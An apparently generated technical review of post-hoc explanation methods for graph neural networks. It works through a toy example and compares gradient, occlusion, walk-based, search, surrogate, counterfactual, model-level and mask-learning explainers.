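# Post-hoc explanation of graph neural networks: mutual information masks and their limits

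## Graph neural networks, and what it means to explain one of their predictions

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which consists of nodes, edges that connect pairs of nodes, and usually a list of numbers for each node, called its features. A molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Citation records, social networks and power grids can also be represented as graphs. In *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) covers twelve fields, including drug discovery, fraud detection and climate modelling, and treats GNNs as the standard choice for relational data.

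A trained GNN does not give reasons for its predictions. If it gives a molecule a 95% chance of being toxic, a chemist cannot tell from that number which atoms and bonds mattered. A post-hoc explainer tries to identify them. It leaves the trained model unchanged and picks out a small part of the graph, called the explanation subgraph, as the reason for the prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, hoped that such explanations would increase trust in GNNs, make them more transparent where fairness or safety is at stake, and help developers find systematic mistakes before a model is deployed. Their method learns which edges to keep under an objective that they describe as maximising mutual information with the prediction, and several later explainers use the same objective. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, count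 GNNExplainer among the earliest and most influential such methods. They also report that comparisons between explainers give mixed results, and that on some datasets existing methods struggle to beat a random choice of edges.

### What one layer computes

A GNN works in layers. Each node's features serve as its initial representation, which each layer replaces in three steps. In the message step, the layer computes a message for each edge from the current representations of the nodes at its two ends. In the aggregation step, it combines each node's incoming messages into one vector, using a sum, a mean or another operation whose result does not depend on the order of the neighbours. In the update step, it merges this vector with the node's old representation, usually through a nonlinear function. Each layer applies the same learned weights at every node, so one trained model can run on graphs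 of any size.

Common layers differ mostly in how much each message counts. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write them all in one form, which for layers that add up their messages comes to this:

h′ᵥ = update( hᵥ , Σᵤ αᵤᵥ · message(hᵤ, hᵥ) )

Here hᵥ is the representation of node v, the sum runs over its neighbours u, and αᵤᵥ is the coefficient on the message from u to v.

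The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) sets every coefficient to 1. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) chose this plain sum in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* because it preserves more information about a neighbourhood than the mean or maximum does. For example, if one node has one red and one blue neighbour and another has two of each, the mean and maximum over neighbours are the same for both nodes, but with suitable features the sums differ.

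Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, scale each message by how well connected its two nodes are. The coefficient in their graph convolutional network (GCN) is αᵤᵥ = 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where d is a node's number of edges plus one, for a loop that they add from each node to itself. Suppose v has four neighbours, so dᵥ = 5. The message from a neighbour with no other edges (d = 2) gets the coefficient 1/√10, or 0.316, while the message from a hub with 19 edges (d = 20) gets 0.1. If one of v's four edges is deleted, the 0.316 on a remaining message rises to 1/√8, or 0.354. In a GIN, the remaining messages keep their coefficients, and this difference matters when explainers remove edges.

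A graph attention network (GAT) learns its coefficients. A small function scores each neighbour using the features of both nodes, and a softmax (which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total) turns the scores around v into positive coefficients that add up to 1. Two scores of 1 and 0 would become 0.731 and 0.269. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) presented this as a way to learn different importance for different neighbours, whereas the GCN's rule is fixed. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021) proved that the original GAT ranks neighbours by attention in the same order whichever node receives the messages. GATv2 removes this restriction by switching the order of operations inside the scoring function, and recent experiments on explainers often use it instead of the original.

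### A network small enough to check by hand

He, Rafiey and colleagues begin their analysis with the simplest GNN, which makes a good test case for explanations. It has a single layer, adds up its messages with no coefficients, and omits the node's own features. Each neighbour's features, multiplied by the learned weights, give one number, and the sum of these numbers is the score z. There are two classes, "+" and "−". The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into the probability of "+", so the network predicts "+" when the score is positive.

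In the four-neighbour example, node v has neighbours a, b, c and d, which contribute +3, +3, −4 and 0. The score is 3 + 3 − 4 + 0 = 2, and the probability of "+" is σ(2) = 0.881, so the network predicts "+". Without c the score would be 6 and the probability 0.998, so the edge from c is negative evidence, an edge that pushes the model away from the class it predicted. The edge from d has no effect. Because the whole computation is one addition, it is clear what a correct explanation of this prediction would contain, which is almost never true of a network in use.

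### The computation graph and the two tasks

A network with one layer reaches only a node's direct neighbours. A second layer reaches one step further, because the neighbours' representations already hold information from their own neighbours, and a network with L layers reaches L steps. The nodes and edges within that reach make up the computation graph of a prediction. Ying and colleagues observe that, for a trained model, the computation graph and its features fully determine the prediction, so an explanation need only consider them. GCNs are a slight exception because they also use node degrees, and the degrees of nodes at the border count edges just outside the computation graph. He, Rafiey and colleagues use a finer version of the computation graph, with a separate copy of each edge for each layer in which it carries a message. An edge may matter in one layer and not in another, but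 in the most common setting an explainer gives it a single number for all layers.

The size of the computation graph depends on the task. In node classification, the model assigns a class to each node of one big graph. Kipf and Welling tested their two-layer GCN on Cora, a standard benchmark of 2,708 scientific papers joined by 5,429 citation links. The model predicts a paper's subject after training on 20 labelled papers per class, and only papers within two links can influence the prediction. In graph classification, each example is a whole graph, such as a molecule to label as mutagenic or not. The model computes a representation for every node, then pools them in a step called the readout, often by adding them up. Every edge of the molecule therefore belongs to the computation graph.

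### What an explainer returns

He, Rafiey and colleagues define the two terms that distinguish this family of methods. A post-hoc explainer works on a fixed, trained GNN. An instance-level explainer, which they call instance-based, explains each prediction separately. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, contrast instance-level explanation with model-level explanation, which looks for patterns that a model has learned to associate with a class across a whole dataset. They also study networks designed to be interpretable, which in principle need no separate explainer.

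A GAT's attention coefficients do not by themselves explain its predictions. Ying and colleagues point out that the coefficients are the same for every prediction the network makes, whereas an edge can be essential to one node's label and irrelevant to another's. Each coefficient also describes only one step of the computation, so it can be large even if later layers make no use of the message it weights.

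What most of the methods in question produce is an edge mask: a number between 0 and 1 for each edge that scales its influence. With a mask m, the score in the four-neighbour example becomes

z = 3·m(a) + 3·m(b) − 4·m(c) + 0·m(d)

A hard mask allows only 0 and 1, so it keeps or deletes each edge. A soft mask also allows fractions. With m(c) = 0.5 and the other three values at 1, the score is 4 and the probability is 0.982. Four edges have 16 subsets, but 20 edges have 1,048,576, so no explainer can try every hard mask on a computation graph of realistic size. A soft mask changes smoothly, so an explainer can improve it step by step with gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, and then drop the edges with low values. Some explainers learn a similar mask over node features.

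### What would make an explanation good

An explanation is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from the explanation alone, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation is removed. In the four-neighbour example, the edge from a is both. Alone, it gives a score of 3 and a probability of 0.953, so the prediction is still "+". Without it, the score is −1 and the probability is 0.269, so the predicted class flips. The same is true of the edge from b. Someone shown only one of these edges could not tell that the other existed, or that c had lowered the score.

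Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement, since the entire computation graph always meets it. Smaller sufficient subgraphs can also mislead. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) points out that explanations can be counter-intuitive if they only have to reproduce the prediction. Papers also use the terms inconsistently. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), a high Fid+ score indicates necessity, and Di Mauro and colleagues use the term in the same way, but Proszewska and Siddharth give "sufficiency" as another name for fidelity+. Checking which edges an experiment removed is therefore safer than relying on the label.

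Both tests rest on the idea of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on. Plausibility is how well it matches what people expect or what annotators have marked as correct. GNN research took this distinction from natural language processing, where *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argued that conflating the two is dangerous. When an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

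In drug research, for example, chemists use GNNs to predict how strongly a small molecule, the ligand, binds to a protein. The input graph contains edges within the ligand, edges within the protein and interaction edges between the two. Researchers intend such networks to learn the interactions (University of Bonn, 2023). *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities* (2023), by Andrea Mastropietro and colleagues, examines whether six architectures do so. For the GCN, ligand edges made up on average 69.9% of the edges that determined predictions, interaction edges 23.2% and protein edges 6.9%. An explanation that highlighted only the contact points between ligand and protein would have looked right to a chemist but been unfaithful to this model. The evidence is a little circular, because the team identified the decisive edges with its own explainer,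 EdgeSHAPer, though it compared the results with those of a second, differently designed method.

An explanation can also differ from the expected answer while keeping information the model uses. On a benchmark built from star-shaped patterns, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that some explainers picked out the stars together with the paths connecting them. This lowered their plausibility, because the expected answer was the stars alone, but including the paths apparently helped the model identify the class.

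Stability, the last of the five qualities, is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when it should. Proszewska and Siddharth distinguish robustness to small changes in nodes or edges from consistency across conditions such as a method's random starting values. Low stability is a warning, but it does not prove that a given result is wrong. An explainer limited to one edge in the four-neighbour example could return a on one run and b on the next, with both answers equally good. High stability does not prove much either, since a method that always returned d would be perfectly stable.

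### Measuring uncertainty

Papers on mask learners state the methods' aims in terms from information theory. All quantities below use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats; one bit is 0.693 nats.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a class label Y with probabilities P(y),

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

With two classes, entropy is highest, at 0.693, when both are equally likely, and it falls to 0 when one class is certain. In the four-neighbour example, where the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, the entropy is 0.365.

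Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once a second variable is known. If G is a subgraph that can take several values g,

H(Y | G) = Σ P(g) H(Y | G = g)

Suppose G is equally likely to be either of two subgraphs, and the network gives "+" a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. The entropy is 0.325 in both cases, so the conditional entropy is also 0.325.

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that knowing G brings:

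I(Y; G) = H(Y) − H(Y | G)

Before we know which of the two subgraphs G is, "+" has a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Mutual information can never be negative because it is an average over all values of G, but this guarantee does not hold for a single subgraph. Cutting the four-neighbour graph down to the edge from d lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 0.5, and raises the entropy from 0.365 to 0.693.

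Cross-entropy compares the predicted probabilities with a target distribution T:

CE = −Σ T(y) ln P(y)

When the target is a single class, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that class. For "+" in the four-neighbour example, it is −ln 0.881 = 0.127. A model that is confident in the wrong class has low entropy but high cross-entropy. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for "+" have the same entropy, 0.325, but with "+" as the target their cross-entropies are 0.105 and 2.303. Kipf and Welling trained their GCN by minimising cross-entropy over the labelled nodes, and most GNN classifiers since then have been trained the same way. Mask learners also minimise cross-entropy, but they freeze the network's weights and adjust the mask.

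## Choosing an explainer: the main families and what each returns

Learning an edge mask is one of several ways to explain a GNN's prediction. He, Rafiey and colleagues sort explainers into five families: gradient-based, decomposition-based, perturbation-based, search-based and surrogate-based. Mask learners are perturbation-based because they change the input and observe the output. Counterfactual explainers instead look for a change that flips the prediction, and model-level explainers describe a whole class.

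The choice of explainer depends partly on whether the user wants a subgraph, a new graph, or scores for edges, nodes or features. It also depends on access to the model, because someone who can only submit graphs and read predictions cannot compute the gradients that some explainers need. Explainers also differ in running time, from a fraction of a second to more than a minute for a single molecule.

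### Gradients

An edge gradient measures how fast the network's output changes when the weight of one edge changes slightly. In an unweighted graph, every edge starts with a weight ω of 1. For a prediction at node v, the score of the edge from i to j is

GRAD(i, j) = ∂Φ(v; G) / ∂ωᵢⱼ, evaluated at ωᵢⱼ = 1

where Φ(v; G) is the output for v on the graph G. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all edges at once, which makes this the cheapest method here. In the four-neighbour example, the gradients of the score are 3, 3, −4 and 0, so they recover every contribution along with its sign.

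If the user differentiates the probability instead, the chain rule multiplies each gradient by the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.105 at a score of 2. The results are 0.315, 0.315, −0.420 and 0. The ranking is the same, but the values shrink as the model becomes more confident. At a score of 10 the slope is about 0.00005, so every edge looks irrelevant. Gradients can also vanish inside deeper networks. A ReLU unit, the most common nonlinearity, has an output and gradient of zero when its input is negative. An edge that feeds only inactive units therefore gets a gradient of 0, even if it would matter in a slightly different graph.

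Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for neural networks in general, reduces this problem by averaging gradients over a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x, and the score of input i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + τ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dτ

The inputs can be node features or edge weights. For edges, a natural baseline sets all weights to 0. With this baseline, the probability in the four-neighbour example rises from 0.5 to 0.881 along the path, and the scores are 0.571, 0.571, −0.762 and 0. Apart from rounding, they add up to the total change of 0.381. This property, called completeness, holds for any differentiable network if the integral is exact. The scores still depend on the baseline, and a graph without edges may be unlike anything in the training data.

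Software usually approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass, but this is still fast. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, timed several explainers on a laptop processor. Integrated Gradients over edges took 0.12 seconds on small synthetic graphs and 0.51 seconds on graphs of 1,000 nodes, while GNNExplainer took 0.37 and 60.6 seconds respectively.

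### APEX: exact integration on a special network

The sum introduces an error that depends on the number of points. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) eliminates this error by changing the network. Its framework, APEX, computes the integral exactly, up to rounding error. Aumann–Shapley attribution is a rule from game theory for dividing a total among quantities that vary continuously, and Integrated Gradients applies it along a straight line.

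APEX relies on PolyGIN, a variant of the GIN whose output is a polynomial in the node features. PolyGIN replaces the ReLU with z + θz², where θ is a learned parameter, and the usual normalisation with multiplication by learned constants. Each PolyGIN block can at most double the degree of the polynomial, so L blocks give a degree of at most 2ᴸ, and the derivative inside the integral has a degree of at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates any polynomial of degree 2m − 1 exactly from its values at m well-chosen points, so APEX needs 2ᴸ⁻¹ points to compute the integral exactly.

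With one block, a single point halfway along the path is enough. Suppose the output in the four-neighbour example were z + 0.1z², which is 2.4 at z = 2. Halfway along the path, z is 1 and the slope is 1.2, so the neighbours' scores are 3.6, 3.6, −4.8 and 0, which add up to 2.4. The PolyGIN in the experiments had four blocks and needed eight points, while the fidelity tests used 50 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The saving disappears in deeper networks, since ten blocks would require 512 points.

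APEX cannot explain a GNN already trained with ReLU units, batch normalisation or softmax attention. The user has to train a PolyGIN instead and explain its raw class score rather than its probabilities, because softmax is not a polynomial. Across five datasets, PolyGIN's accuracy ranged from 0.9 percentage points below that of an ordinary GIN to 0.7 above it, but it often trained for longer. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, it took 800 passes through the data instead of 100. APEX returns signed scores for features and adds them up into scores for nodes, but it does not score edges. Feng and colleagues note that exact integration does not guarantee an explanation that a person would accept as right.

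### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one edge, runs the network again and records the difference:

OCC(i, j) = Φ(v; G) − Φ(v; G without (i, j))

Edge occlusion uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any model that accepts a graph and returns a number. For a graph with m edges, it requires m + 1 runs and returns a signed score for every edge.

In the four-neighbour example, occlusion on the scores gives 3, 3, −4 and 0, the same as the gradients. Removing a lowers the probability by 0.612, while removing c raises it by 0.117, because the probability is already close to 1. Edge c has the largest effect on the score but a much smaller effect than a or b on the probability. Anyone reporting occlusion results should state which output they used.

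Gradients and occlusion can disagree even in linear networks. With two layers, a message can travel from v to a neighbour u and back. If one mask value m covers the edge in both directions, this message's contribution k becomes km². Its gradient at m = 1 is 2k, but removing the edge changes the output by only k. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide in a linear GNN if each layer's copy of an edge gets its own score. They also show that EiG-Search, a 2024 method that scores edges and then looks for the best cut-off, uses the same scores as occlusion in its usual setting.

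Scoring edges by removing them one at a time can misjudge edges that act together. Suppose a network gives a molecule a high score if at least one of two bonds is present. Removing either bond alone changes nothing, so both get an importance of 0, even though removing both would sharply lower the molecule's score. If the network instead needs both bonds, removing either one causes the full drop, so each bond gets full credit for the same effect.

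*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nitro group, which can contribute more as a unit than the sum of its bonds' separate contributions. The paper's method, SeeExplainer, therefore removes whole groups of nodes. It picks the √n best-connected of a graph's n nodes as centres and assigns the other nodes to them, then splits a group in two whenever the halves' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the ratio of the whole. The explanation consists of the groups and connecting edges whose removal has a larger effect than removing a single edge does on average.

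The network plays no part in forming these groups, so they may not match the units it uses. A ring of six carbon atoms has a ratio of bonds to atoms of 6/6 = 1. Splitting it into two chains of three atoms gives 2/3 each, or 1.33 together, so the rule would accept the split, although a chemist would treat the ring as one unit.

### Decomposition into walks

Decomposition methods divide the output among the parts of the computation that produced it. The best-known one for graphs is GNN-LRP, from *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020). It divides the output among walks, which are sequences of nodes, with one step per layer, that lead from an input node to the point where the network produces its output.

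Walks preserve information that node and edge scores lose. Suppose a linear two-layer network passes information from node w to node v through both a and b. If w has the value 2 and the two layers multiply it by 0.5 and 3, each route delivers 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. A score for the input node w would be 6 and would not show the routes. GNN-LRP assigns a relevance of 3 to each of the walks w–a–v and w–b–v. If the network has self-loops, a walk can also stay at a node for a layer, so the result distinguishes a node that matters by itself from one that matters through its connections.

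In a nonlinear network, GNN-LRP works backwards from the output using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Each neuron k divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a GCN, the share that goes to neuron j of node J is

share = λ·hⱼ·w̃ⱼₖ / (sum of the same product over all inputs to k)

where λ is the weight of the edge, hⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and w̃ is the learned weight w plus γ·max(0, w). To score one walk, the method keeps only the relevance that flows to the next node on that walk, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input.

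The parameter γ strengthens positive weights. With γ = 0, the four-neighbour example again gives 3, 3, −4 and 0. Suppose a and b contribute through positive weights and c through a negative one. With γ = 1, the products become 6, 6, −4 and 0. These sum to 8, so scaling them to match the score of 2 gives 1.5, 1.5, −1 and 0. The total is unchanged, but the positive and negative contributions are both smaller. Schnake and colleagues recommend positive values of γ because plain gradients become noisy in deep networks. Readers of a GNN-LRP explanation need to know γ because the size of the negative contributions depends on it.

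GNN-LRP needs the network's weights and activations, and a propagation rule for its architecture. Schnake and colleagues supply rules for GCNs, GINs and spectral networks. Their own tests added or removed nodes in the order given by each explanation. GNN-LRP performed best in nearly every comparison, although GNNExplainer was slightly ahead on one of the two sentiment-analysis tests.

Computing time is the main obstacle. A full explanation takes one forward and backward pass for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. If every node has four neighbours and a self-loop, 25 two-step walks and 625 four-step walks end at a given node. Xiong and colleagues estimated that scoring all the walks in a four-layer network on 1,000 nodes would take more than 10¹¹ seconds (over 3,000 years). *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2022)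 removed this obstacle for users who only want the total relevance of a chosen subgraph, by summing over walks layer by layer instead of listing them.

### Finding the most relevant walk

Xiong and colleagues then worked on finding the strongest walks. The relevance of a walk between individual neurons is a product with one factor per layer. A standard algorithm for finding the most likely sequence in a probabilistic model can maximise such a product exactly. But a node contains many neurons, so the relevance of a walk between nodes is a sum of many products, and the best next node depends on neurons in other layers. Their approximate method, AMP-ave, chooses each node without accounting for this dependence, which amounts to averaging over neurons.

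AMP-ave found the strongest walk in a 1,000-node graph in 0.14 seconds. When checked against a full list of walks for ten graphs from each of four datasets, its approximation was generally good with γ of 0.2 or more, but poor with γ = 0.

He, Rafiey and colleagues proposed a replacement in August 2025. The computation graph has one copy of each edge per layer and no loops, so a standard longest-path algorithm applies. Their version starts at the output, extends partial walks one layer at a time, and carries the full vector of gradients along each walk, so it does not need to average.

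They tested it on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. A four-layer network predicted with perfect accuracy how many steps separated each node from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation was therefore the shortest path from an infected node, and they used only nodes for which that path was unique. The new search recovered 99.07% of these paths, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave. Average running times were almost equal, at 8.12 and 8.18 seconds.

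Both methods used plain gradients in this test, which corresponds to γ = 0. Xiong and colleagues had already found AMP-ave inaccurate at that setting, so the gap could be smaller with the γ values they recommend.

The search algorithm published by He, Rafiey and colleagues is not guaranteed to find the most relevant walk, although they also state a theorem that it does. For each node in each layer, it keeps only the partial walk with the most total relevance. Suppose two partial walks reach node u from the output. The first has a relevance of 2, which divides equally between two of u's neighbours. The second has a relevance of 1.5, all of which goes to a single neighbour. The algorithm keeps the first and ends with a walk that has a relevance of 1, although a walk with a relevance of 1.5 exists. The experiment supports the search as a better approximation, but a user who needs a guarantee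 would have to check the result against a full list of walks on small graphs.

### Searching for a subgraph: SubgraphX

SubgraphX looks for one connected subgraph instead of scoring edges separately. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) argues that people understand connected subgraphs more easily than scattered edges. The method uses Monte Carlo tree search to find candidate subgraphs and scores them with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory.

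The root of the search tree is the whole graph, or the computation graph when the task is to classify a node. Each branch removes one node together with its edges. If the graph falls apart, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. One round of the search runs as follows:

1. At the current subgraph, SubgraphX considers up to 12 nodes to remove, chosen by their number of edges, and scores the subgraph that each removal would leave.
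2. It follows the branch with the highest value of Q + λR√N / (1 + C). Here R is the score from the first step, Q is the average reward of earlier rounds that took this branch, C is the number of those rounds, N is the number of visits to all branches at this point, and λ sets how much the search explores.
3. It repeats these two steps until the subgraph is small enough, then adds the score of this final subgraph to the record of every branch on the way.

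After 20 rounds, SubgraphX returns the best of the final subgraphs. The formula in the second step steers the search towards branches it has visited less often. For example, with λ = 5, a branch with three visits and Q = R = 0.5 scores 1.58, while another with no visits and R = 0.4 scores 3.46, so the search tries the unvisited branch.

The Shapley value measures how much a subgraph adds to the prediction, averaged over different surroundings. SubgraphX treats the whole candidate subgraph as one player in a game and each nearby node outside it as another. For a candidate g and a set of players P, the value is

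φ(g) = Σ_S [ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] · ( f(S with g) − f(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other players, and f is the predicted probability when only the listed players are present. In the four-neighbour example, take a and b together as the candidate. Neighbour d never changes the output, so only the presence or absence of c matters, and the two cases count equally. Without c, the pair raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.998. With c, it raises it from 0.018 to 0.881. The average gain is 0.680. The same calculation for the pair a and c gives −0.151, so the search would prefer a and b.

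The number of sets doubles with every player, so SubgraphX limits the players to nodes within L steps of the candidate, where L is the number of layers, and averages over 100 random sets instead of all of them. It keeps absent nodes in the graph and sets their features to zero, because GNNs are very sensitive to structural changes. But when all nodes carry the same features, as in some synthetic benchmarks, the training data contains no zeroed nodes.

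SubgraphX needs only the network's inputs and outputs, but it must run the network many times. Scoring 12 candidates with 100 samples each takes 2,400 runs for one step down the search tree. On molecules with about 25 atoms, SubgraphX took an average of 77.8 seconds per graph, compared with 16.2 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 for PGExplainer, which first required 362 seconds of training. Without sampling, the SubgraphX calculation took more than ten hours.

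Yuan and colleagues reported that removing the explanation lowered the prediction by 0.55 for SubgraphX, against 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. This test favours SubgraphX somewhat, because its search selects subgraphs for their effect on the output. SubgraphX also requires the explanation to be connected, so if a network relies on two distant groups of atoms, the explanation must either include the atoms between them or leave one group out.

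### Surrogate models

A surrogate method fits a simple model to imitate the GNN around one prediction and returns that model as the explanation. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) describe this family, alongside gradient and perturbation methods, in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for GNN explainers. Any mismatch between the surrogate and the GNN becomes an error in the explanation, so a user should check how well the surrogate predicts the GNN's output before relying on the explanation.

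GraphLIME applies a feature-selection technique, the HSIC Lasso, to the nodes around the target. For each feature k it builds a table Kₖ of how similar every pair of nodes is in that feature, and it builds another table, L, of how similar the network's predictions are. It then chooses non-negative weights β to minimise

½ ‖L − Σₖ βₖKₖ‖² + ρ Σₖ βₖ

The first term favors features whose pattern of similarities matches that of the predictions. The second, whose strength is ρ, pushes the weights of the other features to zero. GraphLIME needs only the features and the network's outputs. It assigns weights to features, such as particular words in the papers of a citation network, although *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes these weights as importance scores for nodes. GraphLIME doesn't score edges, so it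 is a poor choice for questions about graph structure.

PGM-Explainer uses a probabilistic graphical model, a diagram of which variables depend on which. It repeatedly disturbs the features of randomly chosen nodes and records whether the prediction changes noticeably. It then uses statistical tests to select the nodes whose disturbance is associated with a change, and fits a Bayesian network to them. The user gets a set of nodes and the dependencies between them. A line in this diagram represents a statistical dependence in the disturbed data and need not match an edge of the original graph. The method does not need access to the graph neural network's internals, and its running time depends on the number of disturbed samples.

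### Counterfactuals

Counterfactual explainers look for the smallest edit that changes the prediction. CF-GNNExplainer restricts the edits to deleting edges, so its goal is to

minimise |D| subject to class(G without D) ≠ class(G)

where D is the set of deleted edges. In practice it learns a number for each edge by gradient descent, much as a mask learner does, but with the opposite aim. One part of its loss falls as the original class loses probability and switches off once the class has flipped, while the other part counts deletions. It therefore needs gradients and an optimisation for every prediction, and it returns a list of edges.

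In the four-neighbour example, deleting either the edge from a or the edge from b is enough to change the prediction, so CF-GNNExplainer could return either. Other predictions can't be changed by deleting edges. If the node had only the neighbours a, b and d, deletions could bring the score down to 0 but never below it, so the search would fail even though a and b are the reason for the prediction.

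Cai and colleagues illustrate another gap with a chat group that a GNN classifies as a group of sport lovers. A counterfactual lists only enough of the sport lovers to change the classification, and leaves out others whom the network also used. An explanation that merely has to preserve the prediction can have the opposite fault and include members who love snacks. Their own method, NSEG, combines both requirements. It maximises

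P(class changes without the explanation) + P(class stays with the explanation alone) − 1

or zero if this is negative. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the value is 0.7. This is a guaranteed minimum for the probability that the explanation is necessary and sufficient at once, which cannot in general be calculated directly. NSEG optimises it with soft masks, so in its mechanics it belongs with the mask learners.

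Counterfactuals suit people who want to act on a prediction, such as a chemist looking for a change that would make a molecule safe. Deleting a bond in a graph is easy, but the result may not be a molecule that anyone could make.

### Model-level explanations

Model-level methods construct a graph that the network associates strongly with a class. XGNN (2020) trains a second network by reinforcement learning to generate such graphs. *GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) reports that XGNN's users have to write rules for what counts as a valid graph, for example in chemistry, and that XGNN cannot handle edge features or continuous node features.

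Wang and Shen's own method, also called GNNInterpreter, needs no such rules. For a class c, it looks for a graph G that maximises

φ_c(G) + μ · cos(ψ(G), ψ̄_c)

The first term is the network's raw score for the class. In the second, ψ(G) is the network's internal representation of the graph, ψ̄_c is the average representation of the training graphs in that class, and the cosine measures how closely the two align. The weight μ balances the two terms. Without the second term, the search could end at a strange graph that happens to score highly.

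GNNInterpreter learns a probability for every possible edge, and probabilities for node and edge types, instead of optimising a single graph directly. It does this for the same reason that mask learners use soft masks. It trains the probabilities on random, slightly softened samples and assumes that edges occur independently. The method needs gradients, internal representations and the training graphs of the class, and it usually takes less than a minute per class.

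Such a graph can reveal a misleading pattern without hundreds of separate explanations, but it cannot explain any particular prediction. For the one-layer network of the four-neighbour example, the highest-scoring graph would surround v with as many strongly positive neighbours as the size limit allowed. A user would learn what kind of neighbour favours "+", but not what role c played in the original prediction. The second term of the objective also offers only limited protection, because it relies on the representations of the same network the user wants to examine.

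### Where mask learning fits

GNNExplainer learns a separate mask for each prediction, typically over about a hundred steps of gradient descent. PGExplainer and GraphMask train a shared explainer that produces masks for many predictions. All three need to differentiate the network's output, as the gradient methods do, but they change all edges together instead of measuring the slope at the original graph. They look for a small set of edges or nodes that accounts for the prediction, as SubgraphX does, but need far fewer runs of the network and do not guarantee a connected result.

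Comparing a mask with the output of another family usually requires a conversion. Rathee and colleagues turn edge scores into node scores by giving half of each edge's score to the node at each end. With the occlusion scores from the four-neighbour example, a and b get 1.5 each, c gets −2, and v gets 1, although the network ignores v's own features. Feng and colleagues instead select the nodes at the ends of the highest-scoring edges. The conversion can therefore affect how explainers rank, so a method that directly returns the unit of interest is safer.

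Edge gradients and occlusion are sensible first steps for someone with full access to a network, because they are quick, have no training of their own that could go wrong, and show negative evidence. A slower method is worth using when it provides information that they cannot.

| Family | Question it answers | What it returns | Access it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradients, Integrated Gradients | How does the output respond as edge weights or features change? | Signed scores for edges or features | Gradients | One backward pass, or a few dozen |
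| APEX | How does the output divide among the features, with no integration error? | Signed scores for features and nodes | A PolyGIN trained for the purpose | 2ᴸ⁻¹ gradient evaluations |
| Occlusion | What changes if one edge disappears? | Signed scores for edges | Inputs and outputs | One run per edge, plus one |
| GNN-LRP | By which routes did information reach the output? | Signed scores for walks | Weights, activations and a rule for the architecture | One pass per walk, or a faster approximate search |
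| SubgraphX | Which connected part adds most to the prediction? | A connected subgraph | Inputs and outputs | Thousands of runs |
| GraphLIME, PGM-Explainer | Which simple model behaves like the network near this node? | Features, or nodes and their dependencies | Inputs and outputs | Fitting a small model, plus repeated runs for PGM-Explainer |
| CF-GNNExplainer | What is the smallest set of deletions that flips the class? | A list of edges | Gradients | One optimisation per prediction |
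| XGNN, GNNInterpreter | What kind of graph scores highly for a class? | A new graph | For GNNInterpreter: gradients, representations and training graphs | Under a minute per class for GNNInterpreter; more for XGNN |
| Mask learning | Which small set of edges preserves the prediction? | A number from 0 to 1 for each edge | Gradients | About a hundred passes, or training once for many predictions |

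## Learning a mask for one prediction: GNNExplainer and its mutual information objective

Ying and colleagues derive GNNExplainer's edge mask from an objective they call mutual information. The software minimises a loss obtained from that objective through several approximations, and optimising the loss can select different edges from optimising the objective itself.

### The stated objective

For a node with the computation graph G_c, GNNExplainer looks for a subgraph G_S, with node features X_S, that solves

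maximise H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S, X = X_S), subject to |G_S| ≤ K_M

Y is the class label. The second term is the entropy of the network's output when it receives only the subgraph, and K_M limits the subgraph's size. Ying and colleagues describe K_M as a number of nodes in one sentence and as a number of edges in the next.

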